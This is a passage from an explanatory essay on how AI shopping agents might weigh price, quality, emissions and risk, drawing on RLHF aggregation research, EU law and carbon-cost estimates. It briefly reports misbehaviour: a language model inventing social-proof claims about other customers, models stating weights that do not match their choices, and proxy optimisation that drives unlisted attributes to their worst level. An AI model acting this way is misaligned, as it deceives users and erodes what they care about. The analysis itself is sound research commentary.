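| Even | 0.25 | 0.60 | **0.75** |
| Average | 0.475 | **0.585** | 0.525 |

The agent buys B, which is both customers' second choice. This is sensible if the new user is equally likely to resemble either of them. B falls short of Thrifty's favourite by 0.13 and Even's by 0.15, whereas a wrong guess would fall short by 0.40 for Thrifty or 0.50 for Even.

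The compromise works because B happens to be a good machine for both. If B cost 700 euros, its average score would fall to 0.43 and the agent would buy C, Thrifty's last choice. Averaging the options people want, instead of their weights, can produce an option that suits nobody. For example, if half of an agent's users like to fly at seven in the morning and half at seven in the evening, the average preferred time is one in the afternoon.

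The result also depends on whether the agent averages customers' weights or the amounts they would pay. The customer called Even would pay 450 euros for the full improvement in quality, emissions or failure risk, and Thrifty would pay 64. The average is 257 euros for each improvement, and at that rate C beats B by 50 euros. Averaging weights gives both customers equal influence, while averaging euros gives more influence to the one willing to spend more. A developer who promises "the average customer's preferences" therefore has to choose between these methods.

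### When to look for the user's group

The agent can try to estimate the chance that each user is more like Thrifty than Even. With B at its usual price of 550 euros, the agent should buy A if that chance is above 73%, C if it is below 36%, and B if it is in between.

A clue about the user's group is therefore useful only if it is strong enough to change the agent's choice. A delivery address in a student hall might raise the chance of a Thrifty-like user from 50% to 80%, so the agent should order A. A clue that raises the chance only to 60% would not change the choice, and collecting it would intrude on the user's privacy for no benefit.

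Groups also contain people who don't fit them. The agent will buy the cheap machine for a well-paid researcher who lives in the student hall, and it won't learn from that purchase that it was wrong. So the agent needs a way to replace the group's preferences with the person's own as it learns about them.

### Moving from the population to the person

Statisticians do this with shrinkage, which pulls an estimate for one person towards the average of a population. It is a form of Bayesian elicitation with the population as the prior. In a simple version, the agent estimates what a test point is worth to the user as

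estimate = (k × population average + n × user's average) / (k + n)

Here n is the number of purchases the agent has seen, and k is the number of purchases that would provide as much evidence as the population average. To find k, the agent divides the variance of the error in a single purchase by the variance between people. Suppose a test point is worth 7 euros on average, people typically differ from that by 5 euros, and an estimate of someone's rate from one purchase is typically off by 10 euros. Then k is 10² / 5², or 4.

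If this user's own purchases point to 17 euros on average, and the user looks only at price and test score, the agent's choice develops like this:

| Purchases seen | Estimate (euros per point) | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 | A |
| 1 | 9.00 | A |
| 2 | 10.33 | B |
| 4 | 12.00 | B |
| 16 | 15.00 | B |

One odd purchase, perhaps a gift, doesn't change which machine the agent picks, but two that suggest the same preference do. The drawback is that people with unusual tastes get ordinary products until the agent has seen enough of their purchases.

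Starting from a group improves the first guess if the group is right, but makes the guess slower to correct if the group is wrong. If people within a group differ by only 2.5 euros, k rises to 16. A user placed in a group that averages 7 euros then needs seven purchases to get machine B instead of two, which takes most of a lifetime for something people buy once in ten years.

Some recent methods need less evidence because they assume that people's tastes are mixtures of a few common patterns. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes one called LoRe, which learns a small set of shared scoring functions from many people. For each new person it then needs only one weight per function, and very few comparisons can be enough to fit those weights. If the shared functions looked like Thrifty, Even and Practical, the agent would only have to learn the user's weight on each. In *Personalizing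 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) infer a hidden variable for each user, because a model that averages over people who disagree performs poorly for individual subgroups. Both methods still depend on the user resembling someone in the data.

### How training combines its raters

A language model also picks up preferences during training, even about products its developer may not have considered, such as washing machines. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human raters compare two responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each response a single score regardless of who judged it, and then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which is the conditional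 logit for a list of two, with the score in place of the utility. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's judgement but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's income or the instructions they were following. They proved that when there is hidden context, this standard method ranks the options by Borda count.

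An option's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another option. With complete rankings of three options, this gives the same order as awarding 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. For the three sample users, the points are:

| User | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Even | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Practical | 0 | 2 | 1 |
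| Total | 2 | **4** | 3 |

Fitting the model adjusts the scores until each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and an option with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate. The scores therefore rank the options by actual win rate, which is the Borda order. B wins four of its six comparisons, C three and A two, and scores of about 0.47, 0 and −0.47 reproduce those rates.

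Here the vote agrees with the users' average scores, which also rank B first and A last. But Borda count uses only the order of the options, so a strong preference counts no more than a weak one. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns in training to mention it less. The majority then has a little less to read, but the other customers may lose their chance to afford college.

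Borda count doesn't always follow the majority either. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people prefer red to green and green to blue, while three prefer blue to red and red to green. Red wins with 7 points, ahead of blue with 6 and green with 2, although most of the group likes blue best.

A routine step in preparing the data can reverse that result. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), many developers replace split votes on a pair with the majority's verdict before they fit the reward model. The method then ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. Blue wins both of its contests three to two, so it now comes first. Developers who prepare the data this way are choosing a voting rule, though they probably don't think of it as one.

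### What can go wrong with the vote

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable options over ones that some people love and others hate. That is reasonable for a default, which has to serve people whose preferences are unknown, though critics say it favours bland options.

Its sensitivity to near-duplicates is harder to defend. Suppose the raters also see two more listings for machine C, at 805 and 810 euros. Nobody prefers these to the original listing, but C gains points by beating them. With five options and up to 4 points per user, C now gets 9 points and B gets 8, so C wins even though nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives each option less weight if many others resemble it, but the developer has to decide what counts as a resemblance.

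Raters can also gain by lying. If Even pretended to like B least, all three machines would tie on 3 points, which gives C a chance it didn't have before.

The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and lets each option's score be set independently, but a real reward model has to score every option with one shared set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can make the model rank two options in the wrong order even when every rater agrees on which is better. Nobody has traced the dominated purchases in the shopping experiments, or the price an agent will pay for an extra 0.1 stars, back to the agent's raters, so it's unclear whether this failure explains the purchases. Other causes are possible, since raters mostly judge written answers and developers also train models in other ways.

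### Keeping the disagreement

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which a model learns a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. For the sample users, the model would ideally learn a range of 0.25 to 0.70 for A, 0.57 to 0.71 for B, and 0.30 to 0.75 for C. The agent can infer from the wide ranges for A and C that their scores depend heavily on who the user is. If it can't find that out, it can limit the risk by buying B, which has the best low-end score.

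The researchers tested the method on a dataset in which some raters had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful, without labels showing which standard each rater had used. A measure of how much of the variation the responses explained was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined figure showed that the ratings depended on something missing from the data. The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. Choosing by low-end scores cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. These results are good evidence that the method detects when raters have applied different standards, but they provide little evidence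 of how well it would work for products.

No fitting method can recover how strongly people feel if the data doesn't include it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons alone aren't always enough to identify the option with the highest average value. Halpern and colleagues point out that if each rater makes only one comparison, an indifferent population looks the same as one split between two groups with strong, opposing preferences. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to tell these populations apart, as long as the developer records who made each comparison. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for asking raters about three responses at a time.

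Other researchers would change the voting rule. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proposes giving each option a probability, chosen so that no alternative would beat the lottery on average in a majority vote. For the washing machines, the lottery always picks B, because two of the three users prefer it to A and two prefer it to C. If three people's rankings of hotels P, Q and R form a cycle, so that each hotel loses to another by two votes to one, the lottery picks each hotel a third of the time. Nash learning from human feedback, a training method, aims for the same result. Halpern and colleagues report that no method has a better worst-case guarantee on average welfare when each rater supplies one comparison. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes instead that groups of raters influence the model in proportion to their size.

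Lotteries and proportions are fair to a population over many answers. A person who needs one hotel room gets whichever hotel comes up.

### A legal definition of the best trade

Legislators facing a similar problem have sometimes defined "best" in advance. When someone tells a broker to buy shares, they rarely say how to trade off price against speed. MiFID II, the EU's directive on investment firms, addresses this in Article 27 with a duty known as best execution. The firm must take all sufficient steps to get the best possible result, considering price, costs, speed, likelihood of execution and settlement, size, nature and anything else relevant to the order.

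For retail clients, meaning ordinary investors, the directive also specifies how to combine these factors. The best result is the one with the best total consideration, which is the price of the shares plus all the costs of carrying out the order. Suppose a client wants to buy 100 shares. One exchange sells them at 50.00 euros each with 9 euros in fees, and another at 50.05 euros each with 1 euro in fees. The totals are 5,009 and 5,006 euros, so the firm should use the second exchange even though its share price is higher.

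The rule suits shares because a share is the same wherever the client buys it. Once a shopping agent has chosen machine B, it could use the same rule to choose a shop by comparing the price plus delivery and installation. But if the agent used the rule to choose between A, B and C, it would always pick A, because the rule ignores quality, emissions and repair bills years later.

A client's specific instruction overrides the default, but under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... supplementing Directive 2014/65/EU* (2026), it does so only for the part of the order it covers. A client who names an exchange, for example, is still entitled to the best result on everything else. The Commission adopted the regulation in April, and it applies from 18 months after it enters into force. Shopping agents could use the same principle, since in experiments they tended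 to ignore quality altogether once they were told that the user was on a tight budget. But "tight budget" is vaguer than the name of an exchange, so the agent would still have to decide how much of the order the instruction covers.

For professional clients, the firm sets the relative importance of the factors itself. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) requires it to base this on the type of client, the order, the financial product and the available venues. The firm must tell clients what importance it gives each factor, or how it decides, and warn them that a specific instruction from them may prevent it from getting the best result. It must also review its policy every year.

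Clients must agree to the policy beforehand, and they can ask the firm to show that it followed the policy. Few people read such a document, so agreeing to it is probably weak evidence of their preferences, but it gives them a standard to hold the firm to. The directive also bars payments for sending orders to a particular venue when those payments would break its conflict-of-interest rules, and an agent that earns a commission from one shop has the same conflict.

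### Published weights in public purchasing

Public authorities buy things that differ in quality, so their purchasing rules are closer to the problem of choosing a washing machine. Article 67 of Directive 2014/24 lets them choose on price or cost alone, or weigh price against quality, including environmental and social criteria. The criteria must relate to what the authority is buying, and bidders must supply information the authority can check.

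The directive doesn't set the weights, but it requires the authority to publish them in advance unless it is choosing on price alone. A town buying a washing machine for a nursery could adopt Practical's weights, and every seller would know that emissions had a weight of zero.

The authority may publish a range instead of an exact weight, as long as the range isn't too wide. The sample machines show why that limit matters. If price may count for anything between 40% and 60%, and the other three attributes share the rest equally, any of the machines can win:

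| Weight of price | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.59 | **0.60** |
| 50% | 0.50 | **0.58** | 0.50 |
| 60% | **0.60** | 0.58 | 0.40 |

An authority that set the exact weight after seeing the bids could choose one that made its favourite win. If it has objective reasons for not giving weights, it must still list the criteria in order of importance, which is the information that rank-order weights use.

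Bidders also need to know how the authority turns euros into points, because a weight means little without the range it covers.

The Commission now wants to limit the authority's freedom to set weights. Its proposal of 9 September 2026 would replace the three current procurement directives with a single regulation (Jones Day, *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act*). Quality criteria, which can include environmental ones, would have to carry at least 30% of the weight, or 50% for labour-intensive contracts (European Commission, *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*). Authorities could still choose on price alone if their specifications already guaranteed sufficient quality.

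A minimum weight for criteria other than price doesn't always change which option wins. Thrifty's weights already give those criteria 30%, and A still wins by a wide margin. If they get 50%, shared equally among them, B wins. The idea has also had critics inside the Commission. Clifford Chance's *EU public procurement reform* (2026), which discusses a leaked draft, reports that the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board first gave a negative opinion and then approved the draft only with reservations.

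### Who sets the default and who can see it

In procurement, the buyer sets the weights. In finance, the legislator sets them for ordinary investors and the firm sets them for professionals. With a shopping agent, the user is the buyer but hasn't set any weights, so the developer sets them, often without writing them down. The financial rules are a better model here because they regulate what happens when the client gives no instructions. But legislators have no obvious formula for ranking washing machines, and a legislator who fixed a weight for emissions or risk would be taking a side where users reasonably differ.

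Letting users see the default and change it is less controversial. The European Law Institute's *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* includes a principle that users should be able to set a digital assistant's parameters and that suppliers should disclose the pre-set ones. The institute then adopted model rules for such assistants in April 2025 (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). These are proposals to legislators from an independent non-profit organisation and are not legally binding.

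EU consumer law may change soon. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act with nearly twenty new obligations for businesses, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists protection in relation to AI agents among the points that still need careful study.

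An agent can publish its default weights and still follow the advice to keep a user's preferences from sellers, because the defaults are the same for everyone and reveal nothing about any particular user. Once it has adjusted the weights to one user, it should show them only to that user. Sellers will adapt to the published defaults, as bidders do in procurement. This helps users if the defaults reward machines that rarely break, but defaults that reward badges will lead sellers to collect badges instead of making their machines more reliable.

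A broker or a town council can publish its weights because it writes them down before applying them. A language model that reads a product page and picks a machine has no such list, and if asked for one, it may give weights that don't match its choices. A developer could estimate the weights from the model's choices, as Allouah and colleagues propose, though the results vary with the page. The developer could also have the model collect the prices and test scores, then use ordinary code with explicit weights to rank the machines. The agent could then truthfully state in its order confirmation that it valued a test point at 13.50 euros and lower emissions at zero, and let the user change either figure before the shop ships the machine.

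## Sustainability as an attribute

Nearly all of the harm from emissions falls on other people, so a user who gives emissions a weight of zero, as Practical does, will hardly notice the effect, whereas a user who gives quality a weight of zero has to live with badly washed clothes. Machine C emits 500 kg less CO2 than machine A over ten years. An official German estimate puts the damage from that much CO2 at 175 euros. If everyone on Earth bore an equal share of the damage, the buyer's share would be about two millionths of a cent, yet the buyer pays the full extra 450 euros for C. The buyer also keeps any saving on electricity, but the agent should count that under running costs.

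The buyer also can't check what they paid for. Emissions are a credence attribute, so the buyer can't observe them even after years of washing, and shops rarely provide a figure. In *Trading Engagement for Sustainability*, Vestrum, Bergh and Syrdal (2026) used a language model to estimate carbon footprints for 72,000 Amazon products from only 866 measured ones. In a test on 771 products with known footprints, half of the estimates were within 59 kg, but the average error was 695 kg because some were far off. At the German estimate of 350 euros a tonne, an error of 59 kg is worth 21 euros and one of 695 kg is worth 243 euros, which is almost the price difference between B and C.

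### Every weight implies a carbon price

Even's weights make C's half-tonne advantage over A worth 450 euros, or 900 euros a tonne. Thrifty's weights make it worth about 64 euros, or 129 euros a tonne, and Practical's make it worth nothing. The answer to a single question can also imply a carbon price. C emits 400 kg less than B over ten years, so a user who would pay 250 euros more just to halve the emissions values a tonne at 625 euros or more. Few users would recognise this as their view on carbon pricing, but an agent can calculate the figure and compare it with published estimates.

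The social cost of carbon is the damage to society from one more tonne of CO2, expressed in money (Resources for the Future, *Adopting the Social Cost of Carbon for State Benefit-Cost Analysis*). Estimates vary widely. *Damage to the ocean nearly doubles economic cost of climate change* (Jacobo, 2026) reports that researchers at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography added $46.20 for harm to the ocean, for a total of $97.20. *The High Cost of Carbon* (UC Davis) reports a study that included other neglected kinds of harm and reached just over $280, compared with the US Environmental Protection Agency's central estimate of $190. The highest estimates here are in *UBA-Empfehlung zu den Klimakosten* (2026), from Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt.

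| Estimate | Damage per tonne | Damage avoided by buying C instead of A |
|---|---|---|
| Scripps, with ocean damage | 97 dollars | 49 dollars |
| US Environmental Protection Agency | 190 dollars | 95 dollars |
| Study led by UC Davis | 280 dollars | 140 dollars |
| Umweltbundesamt, future generations count for less | 350 euros | 175 euros |
| Umweltbundesamt, all generations count equally | 1,000 euros | 500 euros |

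The currencies and base years differ, so only the large gaps mean much. Some of these gaps reflect which kinds of damage the researchers counted, and others reflect ethical choices. The two German figures differ only in whether harm to people born later counts as much as harm to people alive now. Umweltbundesamt also uses equity weighting, which generally gives the same loss in euros more weight when it falls on poorer people. An agent can't settle these questions by looking up more data. Even's 900 euros a tonne is high but within the German range, and Thrifty's 129 euros is at the low end of the published estimates.

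Market prices for carbon are usually lower than estimates of the climate damage it causes. Carbon News reports that the European Commission set a price of 75.36 euros a tonne for the first quarter of 2026 under its carbon border levy, which applies to imports such as steel and cement. That price follows the market for EU emission permits, so it depends on how many permits the EU issues and doesn't measure damage. EU power stations must buy these permits, so electricity bills already include some of the cost of carbon. An agent that adds the full cost of climate damage to the electricity bill will count that part twice.

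### What people say and what they buy

Surveys suggest that far more people care about sustainability than shop accordingly. *LLMGreenRec* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) cites a 2022 survey of 19,000 consumers in eight countries by the consulting firm BCG. Up to 80% said they thought about sustainability in their daily purchases, but only 1% to 7% had changed their buying habits because of it. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because this is a second-hand summary of a consultancy's survey.

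The two figures can be consistent, because the survey measures whether people care about emissions, while a purchase depends on how much they care. Thrifty could truthfully tell a survey that emissions matter and still buy machine A, because C's lower emissions are worth 64 euros to Thrifty and C costs 450 euros more.

Questions about willingness to pay come closer to measuring a trade-off rate. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a 2024 PwC survey in which 54% of Vietnamese consumers said they would pay up to 10% more for a product made from recycled or sustainable materials. Ten percent of machine B's price is 55 euros. If a user would pay that much for C's lower emissions, the implied carbon price is about 138 euros a tonne, and the user would still need a good reason to spend the other 195 euros of C's extra price.

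Some of the gap between what people say about sustainability and what they buy probably comes from people overstating their concern, since answering a survey doesn't require spending any money and most people like to appear responsible. On this reading, purchases reveal true preferences, and an agent should learn from orders and ignore what users say about the environment.

The competing explanation is that people do care, but price, habit and distrust of labels keep this from showing in their purchases. Nguyen and colleagues describe well-meaning shoppers who get tired of searching through a mass of conventional products and return to what they know. Distrust alone can have a large effect. C would normally be Even's choice, but Even would switch to B if the chance that the stated emissions were real seemed lower than about one in four. An agent that saw only that purchase would conclude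 that Even valued a tonne of CO2 at less than 213 euros, when the true figure is 900.

An experiment by Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, removed several of these obstacles. They asked 529 people to choose an instant coffee or a hotel in Vienna from four options that matched their stated preferences about equally well. Two of the four had a green attribute, either a packaging claim such as recyclable packaging or an environmental certificate. Participants saw no prices, customer ratings or real brand names. A language model wrote the explanation for each option, and the researchers varied what it wrote about the green ones:

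| Explanation of the green options | Share choosing a green option |
|---|---|
| Only how they matched the user's preferences | 51% |
| Also named the green attribute | 54% |
| Also described its benefits | 69% |
| Also mentioned that other customers had chosen it | 67% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, and the difference between 51% and 54% was not statistically significant. This counts against the view that price and habit hide a strong preference, because neither could have influenced these choices, yet people who simply learned which options were greener hardly favoured them. Distrust might still explain the result, or participants might not have known what a certificate such as Green Key meant. Many may also have thought, reasonably, that recyclable packaging makes little difference.

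The results for the other two explanations are harder to interpret. Describing the benefits may have helped people recognise something they cared about. But only the green options received praise for something beyond the user's stated preferences, so praise for an unrelated feature might have worked just as well. Participants' environmental values did play some part, with each extra point on a seven-point scale raising the odds of a green choice by about a third. Because participants weren't spending money, the results don't show what anyone would pay.

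Past behaviour can also be uninformative because people never saw the attribute. *Towards Carbon Footprint-Aware Recommender Systems for Greener Item Recommendation* (Kalisvaart, Mansoury and colleagues, 2025) compared the carbon footprints of about 5,600 recipes with some 247,000 ratings from a cooking website and found no clear link. But the footprints had to be calculated from lists of ingredients, so the people who rated the recipes had presumably never seen them. An agent that learned from such data would give emissions a weight of zero, even for users who would have cared.

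### A preference, a cost or a standard

The simplest approach is to treat emissions like any other attribute and learn how much each user would pay to reduce them. The best argument for this is that users are spending their own money and have different values. The main objection is that emissions, unlike the user's taste in control panels, harm people who have no say in the purchase. The amount a user would pay may also depend on how the agent describes the reduction, as it did for coffee and hotels.

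An agent could instead treat emissions as a cost to others and add that cost to the price, regardless of what the user wants. Economists have long recommended making people pay for the harm they cause, because otherwise they cause too much of it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) makes a related argument. People who carry out a task for someone else take into account that their community regards some actions as wrong, even if their instructions don't mention those actions, and the paper argues that AI systems need to do the same.

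To see what this would change, suppose the agent keeps each user's trade-off rates for quality and failure risk but replaces their rate for emissions with a fixed carbon price:

| Carbon price (euros a tonne) | Thrifty | Even | Practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | A | B | B |
| 350 | A | C | C |
| 1,000 | C | C | C |

The best choice of machine depends heavily on which estimate the agent uses. C becomes the best machine at 213 euros a tonne for Even, 316 for Practical and 643 for Thrifty. At 75 euros a tonne, the agent would buy Even a more polluting machine than Even wants, so a fixed carbon price makes more sense as a minimum than as a replacement for the user's own rate.

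The strongest objection is that the user bears the entire loss without having agreed to it. With carbon priced at 350 euros a tonne, the agent buys machine C for Practical instead of B, which is a loss of 126 euros by Practical's own trade-off rates. The choice prevents 140 euros of damage, so the world as a whole gains 14 euros. Most communities also don't regard buying a legal washing machine as wrong. A government can tax carbon for everyone and return the money, whereas an agent can impose the cost only on its own users, who may then switch to a different agent.

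A minimum standard rules out the most polluting machines and leaves the choice among the rest to the user's preferences. Its main advantage is that nobody has to agree on a carbon price for each purchase, and a legislator can apply the same limit to every shop and agent.

A standard still implies a carbon price, which can be high. A limit of 85 kg a year would exclude only machine A. This wouldn't affect Even and Practical, but Thrifty would have to buy B. Leaving emissions aside, B is worth 95 euros less to Thrifty than A, and it saves 100 kg over ten years, so Thrifty in effect pays 950 euros a tonne. If Thrifty cares so much about price because money is short, the whole cost of the standard falls on the user who can least afford it. Legislators can weigh that cost against the benefits and compensate people. A developer who sets a private standard usually can't, which is a good reason to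 leave binding limits to the law and have the agent learn what its user would pay for reductions beyond them.

### Making greener choices the default

Some energy suppliers put customers on a renewable tariff unless the customer asks for a different one. This is called a green default. An agent also has a green default if it gives weight to low emissions before the user has mentioned emissions.

Recommendation systems can apply such a weight without any change to the underlying model. Vestrum and colleagues took the 100 products that a system considered most relevant to a user and re-ranked them with the formula

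score = (1 − λ) × relevance − λ × carbon footprint

Both quantities run from 0 to 1. If λ (lambda) is 0, the original order stays the same, and if it is 1, the footprint alone determines the order. The study tested 25 values of λ with three recommendation models and three kinds of Amazon product. It measured accuracy by how high the new list placed a product that the user later reviewed.

With two of the models, re-ranking could typically lower the average footprint of the top ten products by 70% to 86% before accuracy fell by more than 5%. The third model, NeuMF, was the most accurate before re-ranking, but in electronics it allowed a cut of only 7.6%. In home and kitchen products, all three models allowed cuts of over 80%. Vestrum and colleagues suggest that this category has more close substitutes. Kalisvaart and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern with recipes, where re-ranking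 made the recommendations much greener with a small loss of accuracy.

These cuts are probably larger than a shopping agent could achieve. A recommendation list for electronics can become greener by replacing a monitor with a cable, but an agent asked for a washing machine can only choose among washing machines. Among the sample machines, the largest possible cut is from 90 to 40 kg a year, or 56%, and it costs 450 euros. The formula has no separate term for price. The footprints were also estimates, and no real shopper saw the new lists.

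The formula also has the range problem that affects other weights, because it scales footprints by the lowest and highest in the whole catalogue. If the highest is 1,000 kg and the shop adds a product with a footprint of 10,000 kg, the difference between two washing machines counts for about a tenth as much, although λ hasn't changed. Vestrum and colleagues recommend testing other scales. They also value λ because anyone can inspect and adjust it, but a carbon price in euros per tonne would be just as easy to adjust, and users could understand what it meant.

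### When steering needs the user's consent

If two washing machines are otherwise equally good for the user, the agent can pick the greener one without asking, because this doesn't leave the user worse off, though it should be willing to explain the choice. Spending another 250 euros to cut emissions is different, because the user gave the agent access to their money to buy a washing machine, and asking for "the best" one is weak evidence that they also wanted to pay for a benefit to strangers.

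An agent could cover many purchases by asking the user one question, "How much extra may I spend to avoid a tonne of CO2?" Most people don't know how much a tonne of CO2 is, so the agent should give an example, such as paying 40 euros more for a machine that emits 400 kg less over its life. That is 100 euros a tonne, a rate the agent can also apply to flights and refrigerators.

Letting users change the default is a weaker form of consent. Customers who stay on a green tariff may want it, may not have noticed it or may not have bothered to switch, so a low opt-out rate doesn't show that they approve. If an agent buys without showing alternatives, users may not even know there is a default to opt out of. The order confirmation would need to state what the default cost them, for example that the agent chose C over B for 250 euros more, partly because C has lower emissions.

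Explanations leave the choice with the user but can still be manipulative. Halimeh and colleagues argue that a system should disclose when its explanations are meant to persuade. They cite earlier evidence that nudges often still work when disclosed, so a developer can't easily claim that secrecy is necessary. They also note that nudges tend to have smaller effects in large field trials than in academic studies, and that these effects can fade with repetition.

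Their own experiment shows why disclosure isn't enough. In one explanation, participants read that customers looking at similar coffees had "widely chosen this product for its recyclable packaging". The language model's instructions included the user's preferences and the product's attributes, but apparently no sales figures, so the claim about other customers seems to have been made up. The researchers found that 99.2% of the environmental claims matched the product data, but their check didn't cover claims about what other people had bought. A shopping agent that used such a sentence to sell a real product would be deceiving its user, even if it had disclosed its aim of promoting greener choices.

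### What happens to an attribute left off the list

A developer might try to avoid all these questions by leaving emissions out of the agent's objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed what happens when a system optimises only some of the things a person cares about. Their model makes these main assumptions:

- The person always wants more of every attribute.
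- Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.
- The system keeps improving the attributes on its list for as long as it can.

Under these conditions, if the process converges, every unlisted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were above that level, the system could still take resources from it to improve a listed attribute.

That outcome isn't always bad for the person, since the gains may outweigh the losses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore proved the stronger result that the person's total utility must eventually fall below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. The second is that at least one unlisted attribute can fall far enough. The first condition typically holds when each further improvement in an attribute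 is worth less or takes more to achieve than the one before.

A small example from Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows how this works. There are two equally valuable attributes, x and y. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. Neth calls them happiness and beauty, but they could just as well be the performance and greenness of a manufacturer's washing machines:

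| What the manufacturer does | Performance | Greenness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts here | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Maximises the total | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| Maximises performance only | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Maximises performance, keeps greenness at 3 | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Maximises performance, keeps greenness at 2 or more | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Maximising performance alone makes the machines worse overall than they were at the start. The last row shows the effect of a minimum standard, which in this case limits the damage enough to leave the total unchanged.

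Neth uses the same example to criticise the stronger result. If the manufacturer starts with performance and greenness both at 2, maximising performance alone raises the total from 4 to 4.25, because greenness can't fall below zero and so its loss is smaller than the gain. The result also requires that things can get worse without limit, which Neth finds implausible. Neth proposes a more modest condition, that some unlisted attribute is above its minimum today and any outcome that reduced it to the minimum would be worse than the present. If that is true, optimising the listed attributes will eventually make things worse than doing nothing. For washing machines, the condition holds if people would rather keep today's range than have cheaper or better machines that all pollute as much as possible.

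A single purchase is a much milder case, because the agent picks from a fixed list and can't redesign the machines. If Even's agent ignored emissions, it would buy B instead of C, a loss of 275 euros by Even's weights. An agent that looked only at test scores would, by luck, buy C, the greenest machine. The theorem becomes more relevant if millions of agents ignore emissions for years, because manufacturers could then win orders by spending less on efficiency and more on whatever the agents reward.

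Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to keep the unlisted attributes at their current levels, as in the fourth row of the table, so that any gain on the listed ones is a real gain. A shopping agent could apply this by refusing any machine that emits more than the user's old one. But it would need reliable footprint data and would have to know which other unlisted attributes to protect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is difficult when the attributes are numerous and unknown.

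The other remedy is for the person to keep revising the objective. They list the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, let the system work for a short time, then check the results and update the list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this improves the outcome as long as the system doesn't waste resources, doesn't change things faster than the person can react, and some attributes still matter more than others. If the system might waste resources, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off immediately. When the two remedies are combined in their model, the system trades off only the attributes that currently matter most and least in each round, holds the others fixed, and eventually reaches the best possible outcome.

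Revision works only if someone notices that an attribute has got worse. A user will notice when a washing machine breaks down or leaves clothes dirty, and can tell the agent to give reliability or quality more weight next time, but won't notice an extra 40 kg of CO2 a year. Developers and regulators can compare footprints across many purchases, so they are better able to discover that agents are increasing emissions.

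## Risk and unknown risk tolerance

The agent has to order a washing machine before anyone knows whether it will break down, so it can only use an estimated chance, such as 10% within five years for machine B. Better repair surveys can correct this estimate of the machine's reliability, but they don't measure the user's risk attitude, which is how much that user minds a 10% chance of a breakdown.

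### Counting a risk twice

An agent can account for a risk by including it in an option's price, scoring it as a separate attribute, or applying a general penalty for uncertainty. If it does more than one of these, it may penalize the option twice for the same risk.

Under Practical's weights, for example, a percentage point of failure risk is worth about 28 euros. If a repair costs 150 euros, that point adds only 1.50 euros to the expected repair bill. The rest presumably reflects the inconvenience of a breakdown and perhaps a dislike of uncertainty. If Practical had all this in mind when answering the swing questions, the agent shouldn't add repair bills or a penalty for risk aversion, because the weight already includes both.

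Double counting can change which flight the agent books. Suppose a non-refundable ticket costs 200 euros and a refundable one 240. There is a 15% chance that the user's plans change, in which case they need a new ticket at the same price.

| Ticket | Cost if plans hold (85%) | Cost if plans change (15%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable | 200 | 400 | **230** |
| Refundable | 240 | 240 | 240 |

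A user who cares only about the average cost should take the non-refundable ticket. But suppose the agent works out these averages, then sees "refundable" on its list of attributes and subtracts 20 euros from that ticket's cost for flexibility. The refundable ticket now looks cheaper, at 220 euros against 230. The agent has counted flexibility twice, because its only benefit here is not having to buy a second ticket, which the agent already accounted for when it added 30 euros to the non-refundable fare.

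The agent can avoid counting the user's risk attitude twice by listing the possible outcomes with their costs and probabilities, then applying that attitude once at the end. Or it can use the amount the user says they would pay for a refundable ticket, without adding more for risk.

### How a cautious user values the cheap fare

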